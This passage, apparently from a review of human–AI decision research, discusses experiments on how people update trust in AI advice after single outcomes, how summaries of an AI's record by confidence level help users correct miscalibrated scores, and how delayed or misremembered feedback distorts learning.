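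Only the first group became better calibrated. The calibration term of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' terms hardly changed. The first group's discrimination did not improve reliably more than the others', so its members had probably become more cautious on all their answers. This would have improved their calibration because they were right only about 70% of the time and had been giving extreme probabilities on almost half of their answers.

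The same tendency could harm a well-calibrated user. Someone who is right 75% of the time, and knows it, might become less sure of themselves after a week with an underconfident AI, while learning that its scores are too low. They would then adjust the AI's scores upward but underestimate their own accuracy, and so would follow the AI on questions where their own answer was better.

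## How single outcomes change trust and reliance

A wrong answer can also make a user trust an AI less on every later question, whatever confidence it reports. In Li and Steyvers's model, this general trust is the baseline $b$, which shifts how the user reads every score. Much of the research on general trust uses an AI that shows no confidence score. Such experiments can't show how people learn what a score means, but they can show whether trust changes by as much as each outcome justifies.

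### How far one outcome should move a belief

Suppose a user thinks an AI has a 60% chance of getting the next question right. How far the next outcome should move that belief depends on how much evidence lies behind it. Statisticians express this as a number of imagined earlier cases, $S$. If $S$ is 5, the belief is worth three right answers out of five. Another right answer makes it four out of six, or 67%, and a wrong one makes it three out of six, or 50%. If $S$ is 50, the same outcomes move the belief only to 61% or 59%. After $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, a belief that started at $p_0$ should stand at

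$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

This is an ordinary tally with $S$ cases added at the start.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this benchmark in a preregistered experiment. The 240 participants, all US adults, used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks of ten questions each: spotting grammar errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. Participants did the tasks in different orders. On each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next question right. The assistant showed no confidence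 score, so the experiment concerns trust in the AI as a whole.

To estimate $S$ for each person, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. The closer the two replies, the larger the $S$. In the example above, the replies are 17 points apart, which is $1/(S+1)$ with $S = 5$.

Compared with the benchmark, participants under-reacted to single outcomes, moving in the right direction but only about half as far. The ratio of their movement to the benchmark's was 0.52 when Biswas and colleagues accepted only the most coherent replies to the "what would you believe" questions, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules.

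The standard has weaknesses, however. It compares people with their own predictions of how they would react, and they may overestimate how much a single answer would affect them. Random error in those predictions would also push the ratio below 1, even for people who updated perfectly. The strictest rule kept 3,430 of the 7,200 belief changes and excluded the rest, either because people's replies failed the checks or for other reasons.

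Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher. Someone who left the picture questions believing that the AI was right 85% of the time would start the next task about ten points more optimistic than someone who left the grammar questions at 50%. Biswas and colleagues consider a complete reset rational and any carry-over a bias. That seems too strict, because an assistant that does well on one kind of question may well be better than average on another, and participants could not know in advance that this one would not be. Whether or not it is a bias, carry-over is a practical risk for people who use one AI for many things, because good grammar corrections can raise their trust in its travel plans, which may be much worse.

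### Reports that did not move

A ratio of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should after every outcome, or that people move the full distance about half the time and otherwise not at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate* to separate these two explanations.

After feedback, 67.3% of stated beliefs did not change at all, and 76.4% changed by less than five points. The ratio of the actual change to the benchmark change was 0.49 across all the belief changes that could be compared with the benchmark. Among the changes that were not zero, it was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.08. People who changed their stated belief therefore changed it by about as much as the benchmark required.

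Biswas and colleagues point out that this does not make them ideal learners. Looking only at the reports that changed selects for larger changes. Someone who rounds to the nearest five will report a three-point change as five and a two-point change as none, so the visible changes look bigger than the real ones.

Rounding could also explain many of the unchanged reports. Suppose someone with an $S$ of 10 has seen four outcomes and believes that the AI is right 80% of the time. A right answer should raise the belief by 1.3 points, and a wrong one should lower it by 5.3. If this person answers in multiples of five, the report stays at 80% after the right answer and falls to 75% after the wrong one. The belief changed correctly both times, but the data would show no response to the right answer. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from the stated belief. Among the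 reports that changed, people who had started with the same belief ended up about 19 points apart depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. A delta rule with a fixed fraction of 0.19 would produce the same difference.

Rounding cannot explain every failure to update. Some participants never changed their stated belief within a task in any of the 30 trials, even though their beliefs were an average of 29.5 points from the AI's actual accuracy. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points at the start of a task to 21.1 at the end. That remaining error is large for people who had seen all ten outcomes and could have counted the right answers, though someone with a firm prior belief should not move all the way to the count after ten questions.

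Biswas and colleagues also tried to identify how each person learned in each task by fitting 18 models to the ten reports. Among the models that generate a whole path of beliefs, one in which the belief never changes fitted best for 35.5% of the paths. A delta rule with different fractions for good and bad news came second, with 26.1%. These shares are weak evidence of how any individual learned. When the researchers simulated people who followed a known model, their method identified the correct model 60% of the time for the "no change" model and 40% for the good-and-bad-news model. Ten reports are too few to distinguish a person who ignores feedback from one who responds to it slowly.

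### Why failures weigh more than successes

The best-known claim about single outcomes in automation research is that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested this with 75 people and an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants looked at a long series of pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they picked the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial, they chose alone, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. Because there were only two options, they also learned whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust on a slider, scored from 0 to 100. The aid recommended "left" or "right" without a confidence score.

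| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

The table omits two combinations that almost never happened. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. When Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the advice was right, wrong advice lowered trust about 2.6 times as much as right advice raised it in one comparison and 3.1 times as much in the other.

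A learner who treats successes and failures alike can still lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. Someone who expects the aid to be right with probability $p$ is surprised by $1-p$ when it is right and by $p$ when it is wrong. If they adjust their trust by the same fraction of each surprise, a failure counts $p/(1-p)$ times as much as a success. That ratio is 2.3 at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. The observed ratios of 2.6 and 3.1 would fit people who think the aid is right about three times in four. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not a probability, but it shows that a stronger reaction to failures alone is not evidence of bias.

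Another result fits this explanation less well. Failures of the 90% aid should have been the most surprising, yet Yang and colleagues found no reliable effect of the aid's accuracy on the size of the adjustments. With only 75 people divided among three levels of accuracy, they could easily have missed an effect. Over all the trials, the adjustments still led people to trust the more accurate aids more. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

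Changes in trust depart most clearly from the evidence in the fourth and fifth rows of the table, where the person first chose correctly and the aid was wrong. Trust fell by 3.7 points when the person kept the right answer and by 5.0 when they switched to the wrong one, although the aid's mistake was the same evidence about its accuracy in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to outcome bias, meaning that people judged the same mistake more harshly when it led them to a wrong answer. Alternatively, people may have switched when they already trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose.

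They also found that correct advice raised trust more when the person had first chosen wrongly (+1.9) than when they had chosen correctly (+1.2). They count this "contrast effect" as a bias too, but it can be sensible. An aid that is right where its user is wrong is more useful than one that is right only on questions the user can answer anyway. Someone deciding whether to follow an aid's advice therefore has reason to give more weight to the times it corrected them.

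If an AI shows confidence scores and the user believes them, an error at 95% is much more surprising than an error at 60% and should reduce trust more. People can't make that distinction when an aid shows only an answer, such as "left" or "right".

### From trust to reliance

In the Delft experiment, participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher had 17–20% higher odds of letting it answer the next question. For someone who hands over 30% of questions, that would mean handing over about 34%. Among participants with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those who were more confident in their own ability handed over fewer questions. Most outcomes moved the stated belief by less than five points, so one outcome could not have changed reliance much by changing that belief.

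Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, directly measured how outcomes affect reliance. In two experiments with a total of 1,511 people, participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They judged 12 couples, two of them for practice, without help, and then judged the same couples again with an AI's prediction shown. In half of the conditions, participants learned after each second prediction whether the couple had wanted another date. In some conditions, they also saw an explanation of which factors lay behind the AI's predictions.

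The AI's prediction was itself a likelihood from 0 to 100%, with no separate confidence score. In principle, a participant could have learned how often couples that the AI put at 70% really wanted a second date. But the researchers measured how much people relied on the AI's number, which they call the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first prediction} - \text{final prediction}}{\text{first prediction} - \text{AI's prediction}}$$

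Suppose a participant first answers 40%, and the AI's prediction is 80%. A final answer of 60% has a weight of (40 − 60)/(40 − 80), or 0.5, because the person moved halfway. An answer of 80% has a weight of 1. An answer of 90% has a weight of 1.25, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. An answer of 30% has a weight of −0.25, because the person moved away from the advice. Ahn and colleagues excluded cases where the first prediction was less than 15 points from the AI's, since the slider moved in steps of five and small revisions were hard to make.

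Outcome feedback raised the average weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved their predictions much less, with errors falling by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, where the difference could have been chance. Explanations of the AI's predictions had no dependable effect on the weight or the errors. Feedback also made reactions more extreme. Overshooting the advice rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of cases, and moving against it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%.

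Ahn and colleagues argue that these extreme reactions cancelled out much of the benefit of relying more on the AI, but their data support this only in part. The gain from advice grew until the weight on it reached about 2, where people moved twice the distance between their own first estimate and the AI's prediction. Overshooting reduced the gain only beyond that point. One reason is that the analysis scored predictions by absolute error, which rewards extreme answers. If a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date, the expected error is 0.42 for a prediction of 70% and 0.30 for a prediction of 100%. Participants' bonuses were based on squared error, which favors the 70% prediction, with 0.21 against 0.30. Participants who overshot could therefore look more accurate in the analysis while earning less money.

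Feedback may also have taught people about couples instead of about the AI. In the full dataset, only 18% of couples wanted a second date. If the couples in the experiment were similar, anyone who saw the outcomes would soon have noticed that most answers were "no" and lowered all their predictions. This would count as overshooting when the AI's number was below their first guess and as moving against the advice when it was above, so both would become more common without any change in trust. Lowering the predictions would even have been correct, because the researchers trained the AI on equal numbers of matches and non-matches. At the natural rate, a couple that such an AI puts at 50% has only about an 18% chance.

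When following the AI had made their prediction worse, participants who saw outcomes gave its advice less weight on the next couple, and their next prediction also tended to be worse. People without feedback showed no reliable change in the weight they gave the advice. Ahn and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust after a bad experience and so miss out on advice that is better than their own judgement on average. This is plausible, but the experiment had no benchmark like the one from Delft, so it can't show that people withdrew too much trust. Ten outcomes are also weak evidence of how accurate the AI is. It was right about 79% of the time in tests. If a participant saw it get eight couples out of ten right, the odds that its accuracy was 79% rather than 60% would increase by a factor of only about 2.5.

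Ahn and colleagues also cite a comparison by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI did report its confidence. The AI's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed each affected their trust more than its confidence level did.

Outcome feedback does not always increase reliance. In *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) asked 900 people with at least two years of hiring experience to choose between two job candidates 20 times and to predict how well each candidate would perform. The decision aid was a formula that weighted a cognitive test at 50%, a conscientiousness test at 40% and an unstructured interview at 10%. It predicted each candidate's performance but gave no confidence score. After each decision, some participants saw how far off their own predictions were, some saw how far off the formula's were, some saw both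 and some saw neither.

None of this had a meaningful effect. Feedback did not bring people's choices or predictions closer to the formula's, and seeing the formula's errors did not drive them away from it. The second result contrasts with an earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Thiele and colleagues, that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than human ones. Thiele and colleagues suggest that experienced professionals may rely on their intuition more than the students and online volunteers in earlier studies did. The researchers also told all participants at the start which tests predicted performance best. Participants could therefore approximate the formula without adopting it, and the study could only measure how closely their answers agreed with it.

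The feedback was also hard to learn from. In an example from Thiele and colleagues, a participant predicted 50% for two candidates who actually scored 56% and 3%. The participant was off by 6 and 47 points, and the formula by 6.9 and 22.1, so each did better on one candidate. Such splits were common because the researchers generated each candidate's performance by adding random noise to the formula's prediction, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If the formula predicts 50% for a candidate and a participant predicts 60%, the participant will come closer about 42% of the time, even though the formula makes the best possible use of the three scores on average. Over 40 candidates, the formula would come closer about 23 times, so even a participant who kept count could not have told that it was better.

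## Summaries of an AI's record by confidence level

Users who see one outcome at a time have to tally the AI's results themselves. A summary does this for them, but some kinds of summary leave out the figure a particular user needs. The shortest kind is the AI's overall accuracy. A developer can also provide a verdict such as "this AI is overconfident", a table by confidence level, a calibration curve, or a frequency beside each answer ("65 of 100 answers with this score were right").

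### What each form lets a user correct

Suppose an AI has given 400 answers, 100 at each of four confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40 |
| 70% | 55 |
| 80% | 65 |
| 90% | 90 |

The AI was right 62.5% of the time, but its average confidence score was 75%, so it was overconfident by 12.5 points on average. The gap ranged from 20 points at the lowest score to zero at a score of 90%.

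Two people use this AI. One is right 70% of the time alone and the other 80%, whatever score the AI gives. Each follows the AI only when they think it is more likely than they are to be right. If the shares in the table are the AI's lasting rates, they can expect these results over the next 400 questions:

| What the user goes by | Right answers (70% alone) | Right answers (80% alone) |
|---|---|---|
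| Their own judgement only | 280 | 320 |
| The AI's scores at face value | 295 | 330 |
| The AI's overall accuracy, in place of its scores | 280 | 320 |
| Every score lowered by the average gap | 300 | 320 |
| The table by confidence level | 300 | 330 |

Overall accuracy is the least useful summary here. At 62.5%, the AI looks worse than either user, so both ignore all its answers, including the one group worth following. Both would have done better by believing its confidence scores.

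Overall accuracy can also make an AI look better than it is. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) used a neural network that classified spots on the skin as cancerous or harmless, and it was right on 12 of the 15 photographs in their experiment. Twelve of the 15 spots were harmless, so a rule that called every spot harmless would have had the same accuracy and missed every cancer. Their paper, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, also cites an experiment in which any statement of an AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on questions with two possible answers. This did no harm if the participants did no better than chance themselves, but otherwise it suggests that overall accuracy works poorly as a warning.

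A verdict has the same weakness as a general warning about overconfidence, because the user who is right 70% of the time has to guess how much to subtract from the AI's stated confidence. If they subtract five points, they still follow the 80% answers and get 295 right. Subtracting 15 gives the best result, 300 right, and subtracting 25 makes them ignore the AI completely and get 280 right.

The average gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy gives users the size of the correction to make, but that correction is the same for every score. This works for the weaker user, who stops following the 80% answers and keeps following the 90% ones. The stronger user, however, reads 90% as 77.5% and stops following the 90% answers, the only ones on which the AI would have helped.

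The table serves both users, but it needs many answers at every confidence level. Even with 100 answers given at 80% confidence, the AI's true accuracy on such answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 74%, so the weaker user can't be sure that their own 70% accuracy is better.

A calibration curve plots the same shares as the table. It suits an AI whose scores can take any value, because a user can estimate the share for a score of 83% by reading between two points. But it usually leaves out the number of answers behind each point, so a point based on four answers looks as reliable as one based on 400.

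An interface can show beside each answer how often the AI has been right at that confidence level, so the user doesn't have to look it up in the table. Like the table, this corrects each level separately, and the user sees the correction when they have to decide. But they can't check it unless they also see whether the AI's answers were right.

### When people hear that an AI is overconfident

The verdict has been tested most closely. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether city photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with a percentage score. People without the AI got 65.1% of such photographs right.

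The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to a version whose confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, which made it underconfident, calibrated or overconfident on average. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average.

Everyone started with ten practice photographs. They then rated their trust in the AI and said whether they thought it was unconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident. Finally, they judged 30 more photographs without learning any results.

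In the first experiment, participants practiced without feedback. In the second, participants got what Li and colleagues call trust calibration support. Before practicing, they read a page that named their AI's type and explained it with an example. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box confirming that they understood it. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

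As noted earlier, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, a later version of the paper, found that without support only 26% of the overconfident AI's users and 29% of the underconfident AI's users recognised the miscalibration. Most users in each group answered "well-calibrated" (64% with the overconfident AI, 67% with the underconfident AI and 76% with the calibrated AI), so the calibrated group's correct answers don't show skill at judging calibration.

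With support, 74% and 76% of participants recognised the two miscalibrated AIs. But the participants had read the right answer before the practice began, so the question largely tested their memory.

Knowing the AI's type did little for their results:

| Without support → with support | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | 4.99 → 4.42 | 5.17 → 5.01 | 5.22 → 4.42 |
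| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 40% → 45% | 57% → 59% | 70% → 46% |
| Right answers gained by switching, per 30 photographs | 3.5 → 4.1 | 5.7 → 5.7 | 5.6 → 4.1 |
| Right answers lost by switching, per 30 photographs | 1.5 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.0 | 3.5 → 1.7 |
| Net gain in accuracy from the AI (points) | 6.5 → 7.0 | 11.9 → 12.5 | 7.2 → 8.0 |

The third and fourth rows don't appear in the paper but follow from its averages. Li and colleagues report a disuse rate, the share of tasks on which a participant did not switch to a correct answer from the AI. With the overconfident AI, this rate rose from 73% to 80% when people had support. Both rates are high, but the rate was also 73% with the calibrated AI.

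All six published averages work out to whole numbers of switches if the denominator is the 21 right answers the AI gave each person. Those 21 include answers the person had already given alone, where no switch was possible. A typical participant would have started out wrong on about seven of the 21, so the 5.7 switches behind the 73% were most of those available. The fourth row is the number of helpful switches minus the net gain, assuming that people who changed their answer moved to the AI's.

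With the overconfident AI, support prevented about 1.7 harmful switches per person and about 1.5 helpful ones, for a net gain of a quarter of a correct answer per person over 30 photographs. People had become more cautious about everything the AI suggested, much as the forecasters who saw their calibration graphs became more cautious about all their own judgements.

Li and colleagues conclude that support did not improve the outcome, but with groups of 42, their experiment can't rule out a modest improvement. For the overconfident AI, the difference with support was 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2.4 to +4.0. Matching the people who had a calibrated AI would have required an improvement of about 4.7 points, so the experiment does show that support did not fully offset the harm from the AI's overconfidence.

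All three AIs were right equally often, so a person who knew that the overconfident AI's scores were ten points too high could in principle have corrected for this, used the AI as the third group used the calibrated one, and gained about 12 points.

### Why the verdict backfired

The verdict may have misled participants about how overconfident the AI was. The page about the overconfident AI used the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. A participant who took the example literally would have read an average confidence score of 80% as a 60% chance of being right. That is lower than the 65.1% accuracy people achieved alone, so the participant would have rejected the advice. The correct reading was 70%, which favours accepting it.

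This can't explain the result for the underconfident AI. The example there was an AI that claims 70% and is right 90% of the time. Anyone who added 20 points to an average score of 60% would have followed that AI more readily than people followed the calibrated one. But people switched to the underconfident AI's answer in 45% of disagreements, compared with 59% for the calibrated AI.

Li and colleagues offer a social explanation. People tend to treat computers as they treat other people, and they may take overconfidence in a colleague for arrogance and a lack of confidence for a lack of skill. On this account, "unconfident" sounded like a criticism, although the page described an AI that was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested. Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale, which fits this explanation.

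Some loss of trust in the overconfident AI was reasonable, because people who had believed its scores of around 80% had just learned that those scores were too high. But they ended up trusting its predictions less than the calibrated AI's users trusted theirs (4.42 against 5.01), even though the two AIs were equally accurate.

A simpler explanation is that participants remembered the verdict but didn't use it. The screen showed the score with each of the 30 photographs, but not the verdict. Users of the underconfident AI behaved almost the same with support as without it, as one would expect if they relied on the low score on the screen. Participants in Stanciu and Fiser's betting experiment also failed to act on a record they had seen. But this explanation doesn't account for users of the overconfident AI, who changed their behaviour a lot. People may find it easier to act on a warning than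 on reassurance.

### What the two experiments can't separate

The support combined a verdict, ten case-by-case outcomes and two overall accuracy figures, so the experiments can't show which of them had which effect. The calibrated group also got outcomes and accuracy figures, along with a favourable verdict, but its trust, switching and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the verdict caused the changes in the other two groups, although outcomes might matter only when they clash with the scores.

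Participants could hardly have noticed the clash from ten outcomes, because seven right out of ten is weak evidence that an AI's true rate is 70% and not 80%. The outcomes also told participants only whether their own final answer was right. With three cities to choose from, someone who rejected the AI's suggestion and was wrong still didn't know whether the AI had been right. Li and Steyvers's participants always learned whether the AI was right, and saw five times as many cases.

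The accuracy figures had a different flaw. Participants saw the AI's accuracy and that of their own final answers, which included any help from the AI. Someone who would have scored 65% alone but reached 77% with help would see 77% beside the AI's 70%, and could conclude that they were the better judge. The experiment recorded participants' first answers, made without the AI, so it could have reported the accuracy of those instead.

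The paper's versions also describe the experiment differently. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues describe a single study of 252 people in two groups, and list the support as a statement about the AI's confidence plus feedback on each practice task. In the version with two experiments, they add the overall accuracy figures and say that the second experiment followed the first.

Running two experiments in succession affects the comparison between support and no support. If one study split all 252 people at random, the two halves should be alike, but with two successive experiments, random assignment balances only the groups within each one. Before the task, people in the second experiment rated their general attitude to AI at about 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.6 in the first. This gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests the halves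 differed. It is too small to explain the whole fall in trust among users of the miscalibrated AIs, but it may have contributed.

Li and colleagues called an AI "calibrated" if its average score matched its overall accuracy, and they let individual scores vary by up to 15 points. They do not state whether right answers got higher scores than wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the "calibrated" AI was right 70% of the time at a score of 55% and also at 85%. A table by confidence level would then have shown 70% in every row, and the most useful advice to participants would have been to ignore the scores and remember the overall accuracy.

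An experiment comparing case-by-case and summary feedback about an AI would have to vary them independently. One group would see the outcome of every practice answer, another only a table of the same answers, a third both, and a fourth neither. Benson and Önkal did something similar with people's own forecasts, giving one group of football forecasters only outcomes and other groups a further report as well. Comparing the verdict with the table would require another group that read only the verdict.

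Such an experiment would have to be larger than Li and colleagues'. The amount the AI helped varied between people, with a standard deviation of nearly eight points, so a study with 42 people per group can reliably detect a difference of about five points. Detecting a two-point difference between two effective formats would take well over 200 people per group. Practice would also have to run much longer than ten answers, or the table would have almost nothing in it.

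### A frequency beside each answer

Cao and colleagues compared ways of presenting the same information, though their displays described single predictions instead of a whole record. Members of the public judged whether the spots in 15 photographs were skin cancer, first on their own and then with a neural network's suggestion. Some saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the network's confidence as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a calibrated frequency.

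A network of this kind outputs a probability that a spot is cancerous. To produce the calibrated figures, the researchers compared several methods for converting these raw outputs into probabilities closer to the observed rates. Each method learns the conversion from images with known answers. The researchers chose beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve. On 50 test images, it lowered the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06.

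A frequency describes an AI's record accurately only if the output behind it is calibrated. If 30 of every 100 spots with the same adjusted output are cancers, "30 out of 100" describes a real record. Rewriting an uncalibrated 90% as "90 out of 100" would describe a record that doesn't exist. When there are only two possible answers, calibrating the probability of one also calibrates the other. In this example the remaining 70 spots are harmless, so the same output can supply a frequency whether the AI suggests "cancer" or "harmless".

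Calibrated percentages did not significantly improve reliance compared with raw ones. Cao and colleagues report, however, that the frequency format let people adjust their reliance to suit the case and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's first answer.

A calibrated percentage and a calibrated frequency express the same number, so any difference in their effect must come from how people read them. A score of 90% doesn't specify what it is 90% of, and some people will take it for a measure of effort or conviction. "Nine out of ten cases like this one" names the group the figure describes. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequencies reduced several common errors in reasoning about probability, including neglecting how common a condition is to begin with.

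Calibrated percentages may also have done poorly because the raw ones were not very bad. People can't respond to a correction that hardly changes the number they see. The raw error of 0.11 is modest, and 50 images sorted into ten bins give only a rough estimate of it. Even a perfectly calibrated network would show an error above zero on so few images. The researchers also used those 50 images to pick the best of five adjustment methods, which tends to make the winner look better than it is, and they drew the experiment's 15 photographs from the same set. A network with a much larger error would be a fairer test.

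Relying on an AI more appropriately doesn't always improve people's decisions. Cao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a frequency format helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability but didn't change the accuracy of their decisions. This is likely whenever the same cases are hard for both the person and the AI, because knowing that the AI's confidence is low is little help to someone who is also unsure.

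The effect of a summary also depends on who reads it. People who described themselves as familiar with probability and statistics were more likely to switch to the network's suggestion when they disagreed with it, and age made a difference too. A format that works for statisticians may not work for patients, who will far outnumber them among users of a skin-checking app.

Participants also preferred calling a harmless spot cancer to calling a cancer harmless, and this affected when they followed the network. Some of what looks like poor reliance here could be good judgement. Let $p$ be the probability that a spot is cancerous, $M$ the harm of missing a cancer and $F$ the harm of an unnecessary check-up. Calling the spot cancer is the better choice when

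$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary check-up, the cut-off for a check-up is a 1 in 11 chance of cancer, or about 9%. Suppose someone suspects cancer, but the network's suggestion is "harmless", with a note that 85 of 100 such spots are. The other 15 are cancers, and 15% is well above the cut-off. This person should keep their first answer, although a measure that counts switches would class this as under-reliance on the AI. The frequency helped by showing a risk that the word "harmless" hid. When one kind of mistake is this much worse than the other, a summary has to show the rates, because users can't tell from a verdict on the AI's confidence which side of their own cut-off a case falls on.

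### Whose record it is

The frequencies in the skin-cancer experiment came from images that the participants had never seen. A summary can draw on a developer's tests or on every user's results, so a new user can start with a record of thousands of answers. With case-by-case feedback, users learn only from their own cases.

An AI's record may come from a different mix of cases than the user's own. One in five of the 50 test images showed a cancer. Suppose that a frequency of "30 out of 100" is accurate for that mix, but that only one in fifty of the spots people photograph at home is a cancer. In the test set, the odds of cancer are 1 to 4, or 0.25, before the network analyzes the image and 30 to 70, or 0.43, afterward, so the analysis multiplies the odds by about 1.7. At home the odds start at 1 to 49, and multiplying them by 1.7 gives odds that correspond to a probability of about 3%.

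If the network responds to each kind of spot in the same way in both places, the true frequency at home is about 3 out of 100, but the app would display 30. That is ten times too high, even though the arithmetic is correct. A user who sees outcomes could notice that most of the alarming spots turn out to be harmless, but a user who sees only the frequency would have no reason to doubt it.

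## Delayed and noisy feedback

Users can learn from outcomes that a summary is misleading only if the outcomes are reported in time and accurately. Li and Steyvers's participants learned each result immediately, and every reported result was accurate. Outside the laboratory, a result can take months to arrive, and the person who reports it can get it wrong. Late reports delay learning, but waiting longer doesn't prevent users from learning the wrong lesson from false reports.

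### Decisions made before the first outcome

If a user asks an AI ten questions each working day and each outcome takes 30 working days to arrive, the user makes 300 decisions before learning whether the first answer was right. After that, outcomes arrive at the same rate as new questions, but the latest 300 are always missing. In general, the number missing is the number of decisions per day times the delay in days. Real waits can be much longer. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking as examples.

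Summaries also delay feedback, even when whoever compiles them knows each result immediately. If a report comes after every $N$ cases, the user makes the first $N$ decisions without feedback. After that, the number of missing outcomes rises from 0 at the first decision after a report to $N-1$ at the last decision before the next, so it averages $(N-1)/2$. With a report every 50 cases, the user is on average about as far behind as with a fixed delay of 24 or 25 decisions.

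The delay before outcomes arrive adds to the wait for a summary report. When outcomes are immediate, a user who gets a report every 50 cases makes 50 decisions without feedback, and a user who sees each outcome makes one. When outcomes take 300 decisions to arrive, the figures are about 350 and 300. The earlier start from case-by-case feedback therefore matters less as the delay grows.

Delay does the most damage when the AI's confidence is so far off that prompt feedback would reveal the problem quickly. If the AI uses four confidence levels equally often, 75 of the 300 pending answers have a score of 80%. If the 80% answers are right only 60% of the time, 36 outcomes are enough to detect the problem, but the user will have received 111 of these answers by then, about three times as many. If they are right 75% of the time, detection takes 528 outcomes, and the delay adds only a seventh.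 If a user who is right 75% of the time alone follows 80% answers that are right 60% of the time, the user loses about 11 right answers on the 75 pending ones.

Updating the AI makes the delay a bigger problem, because outcomes for the old version keep arriving for 30 working days afterwards. If the developer updates it every month, the user may never see a result from the version they are using.

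The first outcomes to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Suppose an AI predicts which machines will run for a year without repair. A breakdown immediately shows that a prediction was wrong, but a correct prediction can be confirmed only after a full year. After three months, every known outcome is a failure, even if the AI is very accurate. Counting only predictions made at least a year ago, including those that failed early, avoids this bias but takes longer.

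### Matching a late outcome to its score

Users can learn something about an 80% score from an outcome only if they know that the answer had that score. When the result comes within seconds, the score is still on the screen. After 30 days and 300 other answers, few people will remember it.

The AI with 400 answers in the discussion of summaries shows what forgetting does. Suppose a user remembers the score half the time and otherwise assigns the outcome to one of the four levels at random:

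| Stated confidence | True share right | Share right as the user remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 51% |
| 70% | 55% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 76% |

Every figure moves halfway towards the AI's overall accuracy of 62.5%, so the scores seem less informative than they are. A user who is right 80% of the time alone would stop following the 90% answers, even though they are the only ones worth following. Real memory errors are probably less random, since people are more likely to confuse 80% with 70% than with 60%. They may also depend on the result, since someone who hears that an answer was wrong may remember doubting it, and so remember its score as too low. That would hide the AI's most confident errors from the user.

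Software can solve the problem by saving the question, answer, score, date and AI version, then attaching the outcome when it arrives. A late result counts as much as a prompt one, and the record is easy to turn into a table by confidence level. The record can also improve case-by-case feedback, because a message about an old answer can repeat the question and the score.

Dihoff, Brosvic and Epstein, in *The Role of Feedback During Academic Testing*, provide some evidence that people lose track of their earlier answers. They gave 95 psychology students five 50-question quizzes during a semester, each with a different answer format. Two formats gave no feedback. The third was a scratch-off form that showed at once whether an answer was right, and students kept scratching until they found the right one. With the other two, students spent 30 minutes reviewing the quiz, the solutions and their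 own marked answers, either right after the quiz or the next day. Two weeks after the last quiz, a final exam repeated ten questions from each quiz.

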